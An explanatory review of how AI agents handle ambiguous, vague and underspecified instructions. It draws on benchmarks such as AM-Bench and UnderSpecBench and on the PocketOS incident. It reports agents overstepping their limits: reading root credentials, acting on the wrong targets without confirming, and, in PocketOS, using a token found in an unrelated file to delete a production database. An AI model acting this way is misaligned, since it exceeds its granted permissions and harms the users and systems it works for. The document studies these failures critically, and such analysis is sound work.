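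As the models asked more questions, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Extra questions can stop helping because the most useful ones have already been asked, and because uninformative replies add clutter for the agent to read. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, with a reward that gave equal weight to whether the report left a question unanswered, whether the question avoided being a stock one, whether it was answerable, and whether it targeted the kinds of information with high Shapley values. The table shows how the coding agent did on 250 shortened reports with questions from each source.

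| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, but it asked roughly 40% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one bug report, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones and GPT-5 nano asked only redundant ones.

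When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. Their own figures make that less certain, because GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than this version's but still raised success to 29.6%. Nano asked twice as many questions, so it may have collected more useful answers.

"What rate should I offer?" is a good question for the discount agent to ask, because the answer affects every email and the manager can give it. She probably couldn't answer "What is the price elasticity of these accounts?", though that might be more useful to know in theory.

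### What if the missing details arrive later?

Users often supply details over several messages, and a system can wait for them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models do this by splitting complete instructions into pieces they call shards. One instruction was a school maths problem about a boy preparing for a snowball fight. The first message asks only how long until he is ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers without waiting for the last detail will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

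The researchers split 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, into shards. A simulated user revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. When the researchers listed all the shards in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the loss.

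Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

The researchers found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers when the user supplied the missing details. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to only 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it had full instructions. Translation didn't suffer, because a model can translate each new sentence without redoing the others.

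Newer models still show the effect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues ran a version of the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). They found that the loss depended heavily on the task and the model, and that the models that did best with complete instructions weren't always the most robust in conversation.

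Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies lower its final score. They replayed conversations with every reply except the last replaced by "Acknowledged", which raised the average final score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset where they controlled for length, the gain was about 0.07 whether the replacement was short or as long as the original. Earlier guesses therefore cause some of the loss, but removing them recovers only a small part of it on average.

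These results complicate the claim by Liu, Zhu and colleagues that the models lack information about the individual user. Liu, Zhu and colleagues are right that the simulated users are unusually passive, since a real manager who read "I'll use 5%" would probably object. But by the last message the user has supplied every detail, so a model that still gets the answer wrong doesn't lack information. Training can also help without any knowledge of the user. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught five small models to hold back or ask until they had enough information. That training alone made the models hold back too much, so the researchers then trained each one to match the answers it gave when it received all the information at once. On the maths task, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

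An agent that expects more details should treat early guesses as provisional. If the manager writes "Offer them a discount" and is still typing, the agent can collect the 40 addresses while it waits for the rate.

### What makes a good default?

When the system can't ask anyone or wait for more details, it has to supply the missing value itself. The obvious choice is the value the user most likely wants. Last year's discount rate is better evidence of that than the average discount in the model's training data, because it comes from this manager's own business.

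The best default depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, as well as on which value is most likely. Suppose the manager hasn't mentioned a budget, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants a 10% discount and a 30% chance that she wants 5%. If it offers 10% and she wanted 5%, the company gives away at least £10,000 more than she intended, assuming that all 40 accounts accept. If it offers 5% and she wanted 10%, it can send a better offer, which might cost £100 in time and embarrassment. The expected loss is £3,000 for the 10% offer and £70 for the 5% offer. The agent should therefore offer 5%, even though she probably wants 10%, because raising a discount is much easier than withdrawing one. It would do better still to save the emails as drafts, which are easy to change.

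As with a cutoff for "large", the agent should disclose its choice, and the manager needs to see it before it takes effect. The agent could write, "I've drafted the offers at 10%, last year's rate. None has gone out." If the figure appears only in a log, she can't correct it in time. The agent doesn't need to report every trivial choice, such as the font or the hour of sending, because a long list would make the rate easy to miss.

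A default must never grant a permission that the user didn't give. The manager's instruction to offer a discount covers ordinary means, such as using the email account she has already connected. It doesn't cover borrowing a colleague's password because the pricing system refuses the change. Even if the agent correctly guesses that she would agree to this, she hasn't agreed, and she may not have the authority to do so. Overstepping is a real risk, because Pu and colleagues noticed agents cutting corners and removing restrictions when they examined attempts at underspecified tasks. If a step requires new access, the agent should ask before taking it, even if the answer would probably be yes.

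### Does every omission count?

The manager also didn't specify the font, the greeting, the order of the emails or which server should send them, and the list could go on indefinitely. If all of these omissions counted as gaps, no instruction would ever be complete, so one might object that only omissions that change the outcome should count.

The objection is right that most omissions don't matter, but "changes the outcome" is too broad a test. Sending the emails at eleven instead of ten changes the outcome, even though the manager doesn't care. Researchers can also find it hard to tell which details matter. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026) uses conversations labelled by whether the user has supplied enough information for an answer. It reports that eight people checked the 504 conversations in the first version and found a systematic fault: the lists of necessary details included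 some that merely confirmed a default. An invented example is a user specifying that a price is in pounds when every other price in the conversation is too.

The test can also be too narrow if "outcome" means whether the agent finishes the task. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age range. An agent will complete the remaining request, "Find me all users". They sensibly exclude such cases from a benchmark about missing information, because nothing in the new request shows that anything is missing. But a user who had the age range in mind will always get the wrong list.

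A better test is whether the plausible ways of filling a gap lead to results that the user would value differently. The discount rate meets this test, but the font does so only if the company has strict branding rules. The agent can't test every omission, so it can begin with the values its tools require and the effects it couldn't undo, and then consider who besides the manager will see the result. This last step would have caught the 40 visible addresses, which no tool would have reported as a missing value.

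## What goes wrong when agents handle all three alike?

A common design has the agent ask the user whenever its confidence falls below a set level, whatever the kind of gap in the instruction. This rule ignores how serious a mistake would be. Confidence also measures something different for each kind of gap, and for some gaps it stays high when the agent most needs to ask.

Suppose an agent asks whenever it is less than 90% sure, and the sales manager gives it her original instruction, "Offer customers and partners with large orders a discount". The agent is 80% sure that she wants to limit both groups to large orders, so it asks which reading she meant. The rule works here because she knows the answer.

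This approach works badly for "large". If the agent assumes she has an exact cutoff in mind, and thinks every whole number of pounds from £4,000 to £6,000 is equally likely, it is only about 0.05% confident in each figure. It will always ask which figure she meant, although she may not have had one in mind. If it instead measures its confidence for each account, it is sure about 218 of the 240 accounts and may send her a separate question about most of the other 22.

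The agent may be unsure about the discount rate only because it hasn't opened last year's offer, in which case it should open the file before it asks anyone. Nothing in the instruction makes it doubt how to address the emails. It may be 99% sure that one message with all the recipients visible is fine, so its confidence stays above the threshold for asking, and the customers see each other's addresses.

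Two benchmarks from 2026 show how agents handle different gaps. Neither measured the agents' confidence, so they test the rule only indirectly.

### Missing goals and missing restrictions

For AM-Bench, published in October 2026, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio, from two existing benchmarks. They wrote each task in seven versions. One gave complete instructions. Each of the other six left either the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change) ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context, runs its tool calls and may let it question the user.

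A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every restriction in the complete version. The last column of the table estimates how many percentage points higher the success rate would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Instructions | Finished | Obeyed restrictions | Success | Asked a question | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
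| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

When instructions left out the goal, agents seldom finished the task, but they rarely broke a restriction. When instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every agent that finished had broken a restriction. In one cloud-storage task, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness finished all three runs with complete instructions and all three without the constraints. It read a packet of root credentials, which give full control of a system, only in the runs without the constraints.

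When the context was ambiguous, agents tended to search instead of asking. They used about 69% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with complete instructions, but asked a question in fewer than one in eight runs. Some of the questions were very good. For example, in a task about filtering bank transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol asked which company to look for, where to save the results and what format to use.

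Nobody answered these questions during the experiment, so the gains in the last column are calculations. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

*Estimated result = actual result, if the agent didn't ask; average result with complete instructions, if it did*

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in two of its three runs with complete instructions. If it asks for the missing goal in another run and then fails, its score for that run rises from 0 to 0.67.

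The overall gain therefore depends on how often agents ask as well as on how much an answer would help. With missing constraints, runs in which the agent asked gained 64.8 points on average, but they made up only 4.9% of the total, so the overall gain was 3.2 points. If agents had asked as often as they did about missing goals, and the additional runs had gained as much, the overall gain would have been about 21 points. The gain for missing constraints was small because agents almost never asked about permissions, not because asking was useless.

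The method probably overstates the gains. It assumes any question gets the agent all the missing information, so an agent that asked about file formats gets credit as if the user had also told it which files were off limits. It also erases any violation the agent committed before it asked, which a real user can't do.

### What AM-Bench's labels cover

Most of AM-Bench's "ambiguous" versions aren't ambiguous in the linguist's sense. For example, one replaces a request for a file's line count with a request for a "suitable summary" of the file. "Summary" has one meaning here, but it is general, since many kinds of summary would fit, and "suitable" is vague. The scoring accepts only the line count, so an agent that wrote a clear paragraph about the file's contents would fail despite following the instruction.

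An "ambiguous" constraint in a meeting-scheduling task is also vague. It forbids retrieving "clearly credential-bearing or secret material". The word "clearly" limits the ban to clear cases, so on a natural reading the agent may open a file whose status is doubtful. The tools describe one such file as the profile "used to confirm final submission boundaries". Opening it counts as a violation, even though the description makes it sound like part of the job.

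The version with missing constraints goes further. It tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which is the material the complete version bans, and its tool descriptions no longer warn that this material contains credentials. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this wording encourages the agent to look. An agent that looks has obeyed the only instruction it received, so the 0.0% success rate is weak evidence about its judgement. A careful agent might still stop and report the credentials once it saw them, but the scoring gives no credit for that.

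The share of runs in which agents asked is a more useful measure because it doesn't depend on the hidden restrictions. Agents asked most often when they had no goal, and so no obvious next step, and least often when they could carry on. An agent that can finish its task and sees no sign of a restriction has little reason to be uncertain, so lowering its confidence threshold probably wouldn't help much.

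### Guessing at the target

The second benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, where a mistake can damage a live system. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 69 families of routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, each with one correct action. They wrote 32 prompts for each family, 2,208 in total, varying how clearly the prompt states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do, which they call blast radius (two levels). At the least precise levels, the prompt identifies the target with a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects.

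The study tested five model-harness pairs with approval prompts turned off. After each run, a script compared the system with its earlier state to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. The table compares the clearest wording with the least clear, or low blast radius with high. The last two columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| What varied | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target |
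|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Certainty of the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

The fall from 67.9% to 8.6% is partly a result of the design. If "the old one" fits several branches and only one counts as correct, even a capable agent can't reliably identify it from the words. The share of runs in which agents acted anyway, 59.5%, is more informative. Ji and colleagues report that the agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted without confirming it. They were almost as willing to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system as when it would stay contained. An agent that considered the harm a mistake could do would have acted less often when the system was shared or live.

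In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it crossed at least one boundary, meaning that it changed the wrong object or did too much. As a share of all runs, the figure is 27.0–46.3%. The abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", without the qualification that the introduction correctly includes.

Comparing agents only on the runs in which they acted can hide a difference in how often they cross boundaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness both crossed a boundary in about 56% of those runs. But DeepSeek-V4 acted in 83.0% of its runs and Haiku in 48.4%, so DeepSeek-V4 crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all runs and Haiku in 27.0%. DeepSeek-V4 also completed more tasks safely, 36.8% against 21.4%. Choosing it over Haiku adds about 15 safe successes and 19 violations per 100 tasks, and the extra successes don't justify the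 extra violations if a violation means deleting somebody else's work.

One column of the published results, the share of runs in which the agent neither did the task nor crossed a boundary, can't be right as defined. That share, the safe successes and the violations should add up to 100%, but for Haiku in OpenCode they add up to 117%. The figures used here come from other columns, which are consistent with each other.

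### When do agents ask?

Agents in UnderSpecBench asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not always as the action became less clear. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs when the prompt stated the action most clearly, 33.9% and 63.1% at the next two levels, and 49.6% at the least clear level. Blast radius made little difference.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. When the target is uncertain, the agent can see the candidates and ask, for example, which branch the user means. When the whole request is vague, it has no obvious question to ask. A large blast radius is a sign of danger, but it doesn't identify a missing fact that the agent could ask about.

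The counting method may exaggerate the pattern. Questions counted only if a user could answer them and the agent took no action in that run, so a general "What would you like me to do?" might not have qualified. But the explanation fits AM-Bench too, where agents asked far more often about a missing goal than about a restriction they had no reason to suspect.

Like AM-Bench's labels, these levels don't correspond to the linguistic kinds. "The old one" doesn't specify which object the user means, and "old" is also vague. The prompts with unclear actions also contain more signs that the system is live, so the drop in performance could come from the missing information, the added signs or both. So the results can't show how agents respond to ambiguity, vagueness or underspecification on its own.

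The harness strongly affects how often a model asks questions, so a question isn't a direct sign of the model's uncertainty. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. In AM-Bench, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs where the instructions had a gap, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Agents in NullClaw also asked more often than the others when the instructions were complete, so part of the difference is a general readiness to ask. A developer who sets one confidence threshold and then changes the harness may get a very different number of questions.

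### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues cite a real incident as an example of underspecification. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, Cursor's coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. Ji and colleagues say that the user meant the work to stay there but that the instruction didn't enforce this limit.

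Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes a fuller account from the founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task, the agent ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked.

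Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. It adds that Railway's programming interface ran such deletions immediately, although the company's website allowed 48 hours to undo them. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported Crane's early statement that three months of bookings were gone, but Railway has since recovered the data. The company has also extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

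On both accounts, "underspecified instruction" is a poor description of what went wrong. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, so it didn't misread a request to do so, and it didn't misplace a vague boundary either. It lacked a fact it could have looked up: whether the volume served the live system as well as staging. It also lacked permission to delete anything or to use that token, and only Crane could give that permission. More detailed instructions might have helped, but a user can't list every destructive step an agent might take while doing something else.

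One of the agent's rules, which it quoted afterwards, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose plainly does. The agent acknowledged this in its explanation, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push". That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced it after the event, in reply to a question.

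A confidence threshold would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had doubted its guess, whereas the rule requiring an agent to ask before using new access would have applied however sure it was. Huang and colleagues similarly advise harness developers that an agent shouldn't treat its ability to perform a step as evidence that it is allowed to.

### Sorting the gap before responding

A better design has the agent work out what is missing, and why, before it decides whether to ask. For the discount instruction, it could proceed as follows:

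1. List what the action needs. An offer needs recipients, a rate and an end date. The agent also needs the authority to make the offer, and it should consider everyone who will see the result.
2. Look up whatever a record can settle, such as the size of each order and last year's rate.
3. Set aside anything that requires permission, which no guess can supply.
4. Drop the gaps that don't matter, such as the font, because the manager would be equally happy with any plausible choice.
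5. Sort each remaining gap by her words: two meanings make it ambiguity, borderline orders make it vagueness, and a missing detail makes it underspecification.

The agent then asks a separate question about each kind, with a separate fallback in case the manager doesn't reply. Suppose the agent has found that last year's rate was 10% and that the pricing system blocks unapproved discounts above 5%.

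| Gap | Question | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: does "with large orders" limit customers too? | "Should all 200 customers get the offer, or only those with large orders?" | Include only accounts that qualify on both readings |
| Vagueness: which orders are "large"? | "I plan to start at £5,000, which leaves out ten accounts between £4,000 and £4,999. Should I include them?" | Use £5,000 for every account and tell her |
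| Underspecification: what is the rate? | "Last year's rate was 10%. Should I use it again?" | Prepare drafts at 10% and send nothing |
| Missing permission: may the agent exceed 5%? | "Who can approve 10%?" | Leave the block in place |

The gaps also delay different amounts of work. The reading and the cutoff affect only some of the accounts, since the 28 with orders of £6,000 or more qualify on either reading and at any acceptable cutoff. But the agent can't send even those 28 emails without a rate, so it should ask about the rate and the reading in the same message, as separate questions. It can ask about the cutoff after she replies. If she wants to include every customer, "large" matters only for the partners, and the agent should recount the borderline accounts before asking about them.

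The agent will sometimes misclassify a gap, for example by treating "large" as vague when the manager has a fixed figure in mind. The question in the table still works, because she can reply with the figure. When the agent can't tell which kind of gap it faces, it should propose a value, show its effect and invite a correction.

Permissions need more care, because a person may say "yes" quickly without considering the request. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, but Anthropic also gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a mode with fewer prompts. A person can easily approve "continue with pricing update" without thinking, but with "Approve 10% off for 40 accounts, at a cost of at least £20,000" she can see what she is agreeing to.

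Neither benchmark tested a procedure like this one. Making the list takes time, and a long list may give the agent more to ask about. The fourth step is meant to limit the questions, but it depends on the agent's idea of what the manager cares about, which may be wrong. For a task that is easy to redo, such as drafting a single email, the agent may do better to skip the list and show her a draft.

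## How does merging the three distort evaluation?

Researchers test whether such a procedure helps by scoring what agents do, and many tests accept only one answer per instruction. Suppose a test of the discount instruction accepts only a 10% offer to the 40 accounts with orders of £5,000 or more. An agent that writes to 210 accounts fails, although the instruction allows that reading. An agent that counts orders of £4,500 or more as "large" and writes to 46 accounts also fails, although that threshold is as reasonable as £5,000. An agent that guesses the 10% rate passes, but one that stops to ask for the rate fails if nobody is there to answer.

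Tests like LHAW reward guessing even more, because they count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds. AM-Bench has the opposite fault when it fails agents for breaking restrictions that nobody told them about.

A single total also hides what an agent is bad at. Suppose two agents take a test with ten instructions of each kind. One handles nine of the ambiguous instructions well, six of the vague ones and three of the underspecified ones. The other handles three, six and nine. Both score 60%, but they need different improvements. If the test had 20 ambiguous instructions and five of each other kind, the first agent would score 75% and the second 45%, with the same abilities. A benchmark for "ambiguity" can therefore put either agent ahead, depending on what its designers count as ambiguous.

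### Accepting more than one answer

One fix is to accept every answer that a reasonable person could defend, but this works only for "large", where any cutoff from £4,000 to £6,000 respects the clear cases. It is too lenient on an agent that picks the wrong reading, because the manager meant only one of them. It is useless for the rate, because every rate fits her words and so every agent would pass. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* names ambiguity and vagueness as separate reasons why an instruction may have no single correct response, and the two need separate fixes.

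The same problem affects scoring. Developers often use a language model as a judge. To check it, they collect human ratings, treat the most common one as correct, and count how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to this check when several ratings are defensible. It compares forced choices, where raters pick one answer, with response sets, where they tick every answer they find reasonable.

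Suppose ten people judge whether an agent followed the discount instruction when it started "large" at £4,800, and all ten think "yes" and "no" are both defensible. Forced to choose, eight say yes. A model judge that shares their view exactly, but settles such cases with a "no", counts as wrong. A judge that can see no case for "no" counts as right. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal which other answers people would have accepted. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable solves the problem. In their simulations, one rating per item in a task with no such gap selected judges as good as three ratings per item did in a task with one. (They call a rating task "underspecified" when raters can't express "both", which is a different sense from the one used for the missing discount rate.)

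The researchers then tested five models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The human data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so they had to assume what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual check picked the best judge. When they assumed 30%, it picked a judge that made the same decision as people on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best of the five. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports losses of up to 31% from the usual approach.

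A response set shows that a rater would accept two answers, but not why. She may see two readings, consider the case borderline, or lack a fact she needs to decide.

### Unsure people and divided groups

A majority vote also conflates each rater's uncertainty with disagreement between raters. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured the two separately by having raters mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range means the rater is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean that raters are confident but disagree. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the disagreement score compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected if ranges of the same widths were placed at random.

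Crowdworkers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussions. For each task, one group of 25 saw only the items. A second group of 25 also saw context, either a sentence using each word or the comment that the rated one replied to. A third group of 25 received extra guidelines, such as a rule that opposites like "light" and "dark" count as similar. Other workers had written these guidelines after discussing their own disagreements.

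| Treatment and effect | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context: fall in individual uncertainty on the most uncertain 10% of items | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Guidelines: fall in disagreement on the most disputed 10% of items | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Context: rise in disagreement across all items | 2.06% | 3.54% |

Ten per cent of the 50 items is only five, and each item had about five raters per condition. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme on a second measurement, so part of each fall might have happened without the treatment. But the other treatment produced no significant fall on the same items, which suggests that matching the treatment to the problem mattered.

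The evidence that uniform treatment does harm is weaker. Neither rise in disagreement was significant at the 1% level the researchers set. Giving everyone the guidelines slightly raised both uncertainty and disagreement across all items, but not significantly. In a simulation, Chen and Zhang added context to the most uncertain items and guidelines to the most disputed ones. Average uncertainty and disagreement both fell, but not significantly, partly because at least 80% of the items kept their original ratings.

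Chen and Zhang use "ambiguity" for an individual's uncertainty, whatever its cause. Their items include the ambiguous word "bank", the vague word "toxic", and a reply that is underspecified because it is shown without the comment it answers. Context can clarify which meaning of "bank" is intended or supply the missing comment, but it can't give "toxic" a sharp boundary.

Measuring uncertainty can also miss ambiguity. Raters became less sure how similar "bank" and "money" are when given the context "He sat on the bank of the river". Apparently they hadn't been thinking of riverbanks before, so they had no reason to mark a wide range. If everyone who tests the discount instruction assumes that only large orders qualify, they will think the instruction is clear and that an agent that notices the other reading is confused.

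### Scoring a rule by how people apply it

A measure called DELTA replaces opinions about a text with decisions about cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. A rater's verdict, *x*, is 1 if she says only that the policy permits it, 0 if she says only that the policy prohibits it, and 0.5 if she says neither or both. If *x̄* is the average verdict, the disagreement score for the case is:

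*d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)*

For each case, *d* runs from 0, when everyone gives the same definite verdict, to 1, when the average verdict is 0.5. A policy's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases.

The score splits exactly into doubt within raters and disagreement between them. Let *s²* be the variance of the verdicts, meaning their average squared distance from *x̄*. The average of *x²* is then *x̄² + s²*, so:

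*average of x(1 − x) = x̄ − (x̄² + s²) = x̄(1 − x̄) − s²*

Moving *s²* to the other side and multiplying by 4 gives:

*d = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4s²*

The within-rater part, *4 × average of x(1 − x)*, is zero if every rater gives a definite 0 or 1. The between-rater part, *4s²*, is zero if all raters give the same verdict. The table shows three groups of ten raters.

| Verdicts | Average | Within raters | Between raters | *d* |
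|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at 1, five at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at 1, two at 0.5, four at 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three groups score 1, so a developer who saw only the total wouldn't know whether the raters were all undecided and needed more information, or had all decided and needed to settle a dispute.

Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 university speech policies that they wrote and 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged the cases under each policy, as did a language model playing 30 invented stakeholders. The human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that they put the policies in the same order. That is a moderate match, and it comes from one topic. When models rated each policy's ambiguity directly, their ratings matched the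 human scores much less well.

Direct ratings did even worse on a set of 20 policies designed to mislead them. Ten sounded vague but led the simulated raters to agree, while ten sounded concrete but depended on a disputed term. DELTA ranked the ten that produced agreement as the least ambiguous, and the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. This is limited evidence for DELTA because the researchers wrote the simulated raters to disagree about the disputed terms. They acknowledge that they designed the set to expose direct ratings and that someone could design one on which DELTA fails. A DELTA score also depends on the chosen cases and raters, so it can't be compared with a score from another study.

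### What DELTA's two parts don't separate

Ambiguity and vagueness can each cause disagreement between raters or doubt within them, so neither result shows which one is present. Suppose 20 raters decide whether a customer with a £5,000 order qualifies for the discount. If they all think only large orders count, but half set the threshold for "large" below £5,000 and half set it above, they split ten to ten. If the order is for £1,000, and half the raters think every customer qualifies while the other half reject the order as too small, they split ten to ten again. Both cases have a *d* of 1, all of it between raters, but the vagueness of "large" causes the disagreement in the first and the ambiguous sentence structure causes it in the second. A rater who notices both readings and can't choose between them may also give the same 0.5 as one who finds an order borderline.

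An instruction that omits a detail can receive any score, depending on how raters treat the omission. If all 20 raters say that the instruction permits a 5% discount, *d* is 0. If they all say that it neither permits nor prohibits 5%, because it doesn't mention a rate, *d* is 1. Dong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy bans students from using AI for homework and a student uses AI to quiz herself. Raters may say neither "permits" nor "prohibits" because the policy doesn't address the case. One of the 20 speech policies reads, in full, "The university affirms its commitment to truth." It could score high just because it doesn't address most campus disputes.

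Dong and colleagues used DELTA to test the common belief that ambiguous wording helps opponents reach a compromise. In four public online discussions, statements with higher scores didn't reliably win more support from both sides. But to reach a compromise, negotiators value wording that lets each side feel sure of its own reading, and statements that leave everyone unsure can get equally high total scores. Testing the between-rater part of the score alone might give a different result.

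### A sliding boundary or two camps?

A better way to tell ambiguity from vagueness may be to vary the cases along one dimension and see who changes their verdict. This is an inference from the studies described here, none of which tested it on instructions to AI systems. If an instruction is vague, support for a verdict should change gradually as the cases change, because people put the boundary in different places. If it is ambiguous, the same people should stay on the same side over a long run of cases.

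In the table, 20 raters decide whether a customer qualifies for the discount, and the cutoffs they use for "large" are spread evenly from £4,000 to £6,000. In the last column, 10 of the raters think the condition applies only to partners, so they include every customer.

| Customer's order | Raters who say yes if all apply the condition to customers | Raters who say yes if half apply it only to partners |
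|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| £3,000 | 0 | 10 |
| £4,400 | 4 | 12 |
| £5,000 | 10 | 15 |
| £5,600 | 16 | 18 |
| £7,000 | 20 | 20 |

At £1,000 and £3,000, nobody thinks the order is large, but the same ten people say yes each time. The test needs each rater's verdicts, because 20 people answering at random could also average 50%. It also needs cases where the two readings give different results. If the researchers asked only about partners, the results would be identical under both readings and wouldn't show the split between raters.

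The idea has a precedent in psychology. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 students which of 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, such as fruits and sports. People who differ only in their cutoffs for membership should rank the items in the same order, while people who use different criteria should rank them in different orders. For example, someone who thinks a sport must be strenuous will rank hiking above darts, but someone who thinks it needs rules will do the reverse.

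Verheyen and Storms fitted a statistical model that could divide the students into groups that ordered a category's items differently. One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but the other five categories needed two or three. For sports, the students split 51% to 49% into two groups, though the groups' orders still correlated at 0.91. The groups differed most clearly on a few items, including hiking, darts, chess and billiards, and a study that left those out might have found only one group.

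Raters can split into stable camps even when a word has only one meaning. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* uses the same kind of model but calls differences in criteria a form of vagueness, and few dictionaries would list "strenuous activity" and "activity with rules" as separate senses of "sport". Camps can also form because facts are missing, as when the sales team has a firm cutoff of £4,000 and the finance team has one of £6,000. Researchers can use the pattern to decide where to look, but they still need a linguistic test or an explanation from the raters to find the cause.

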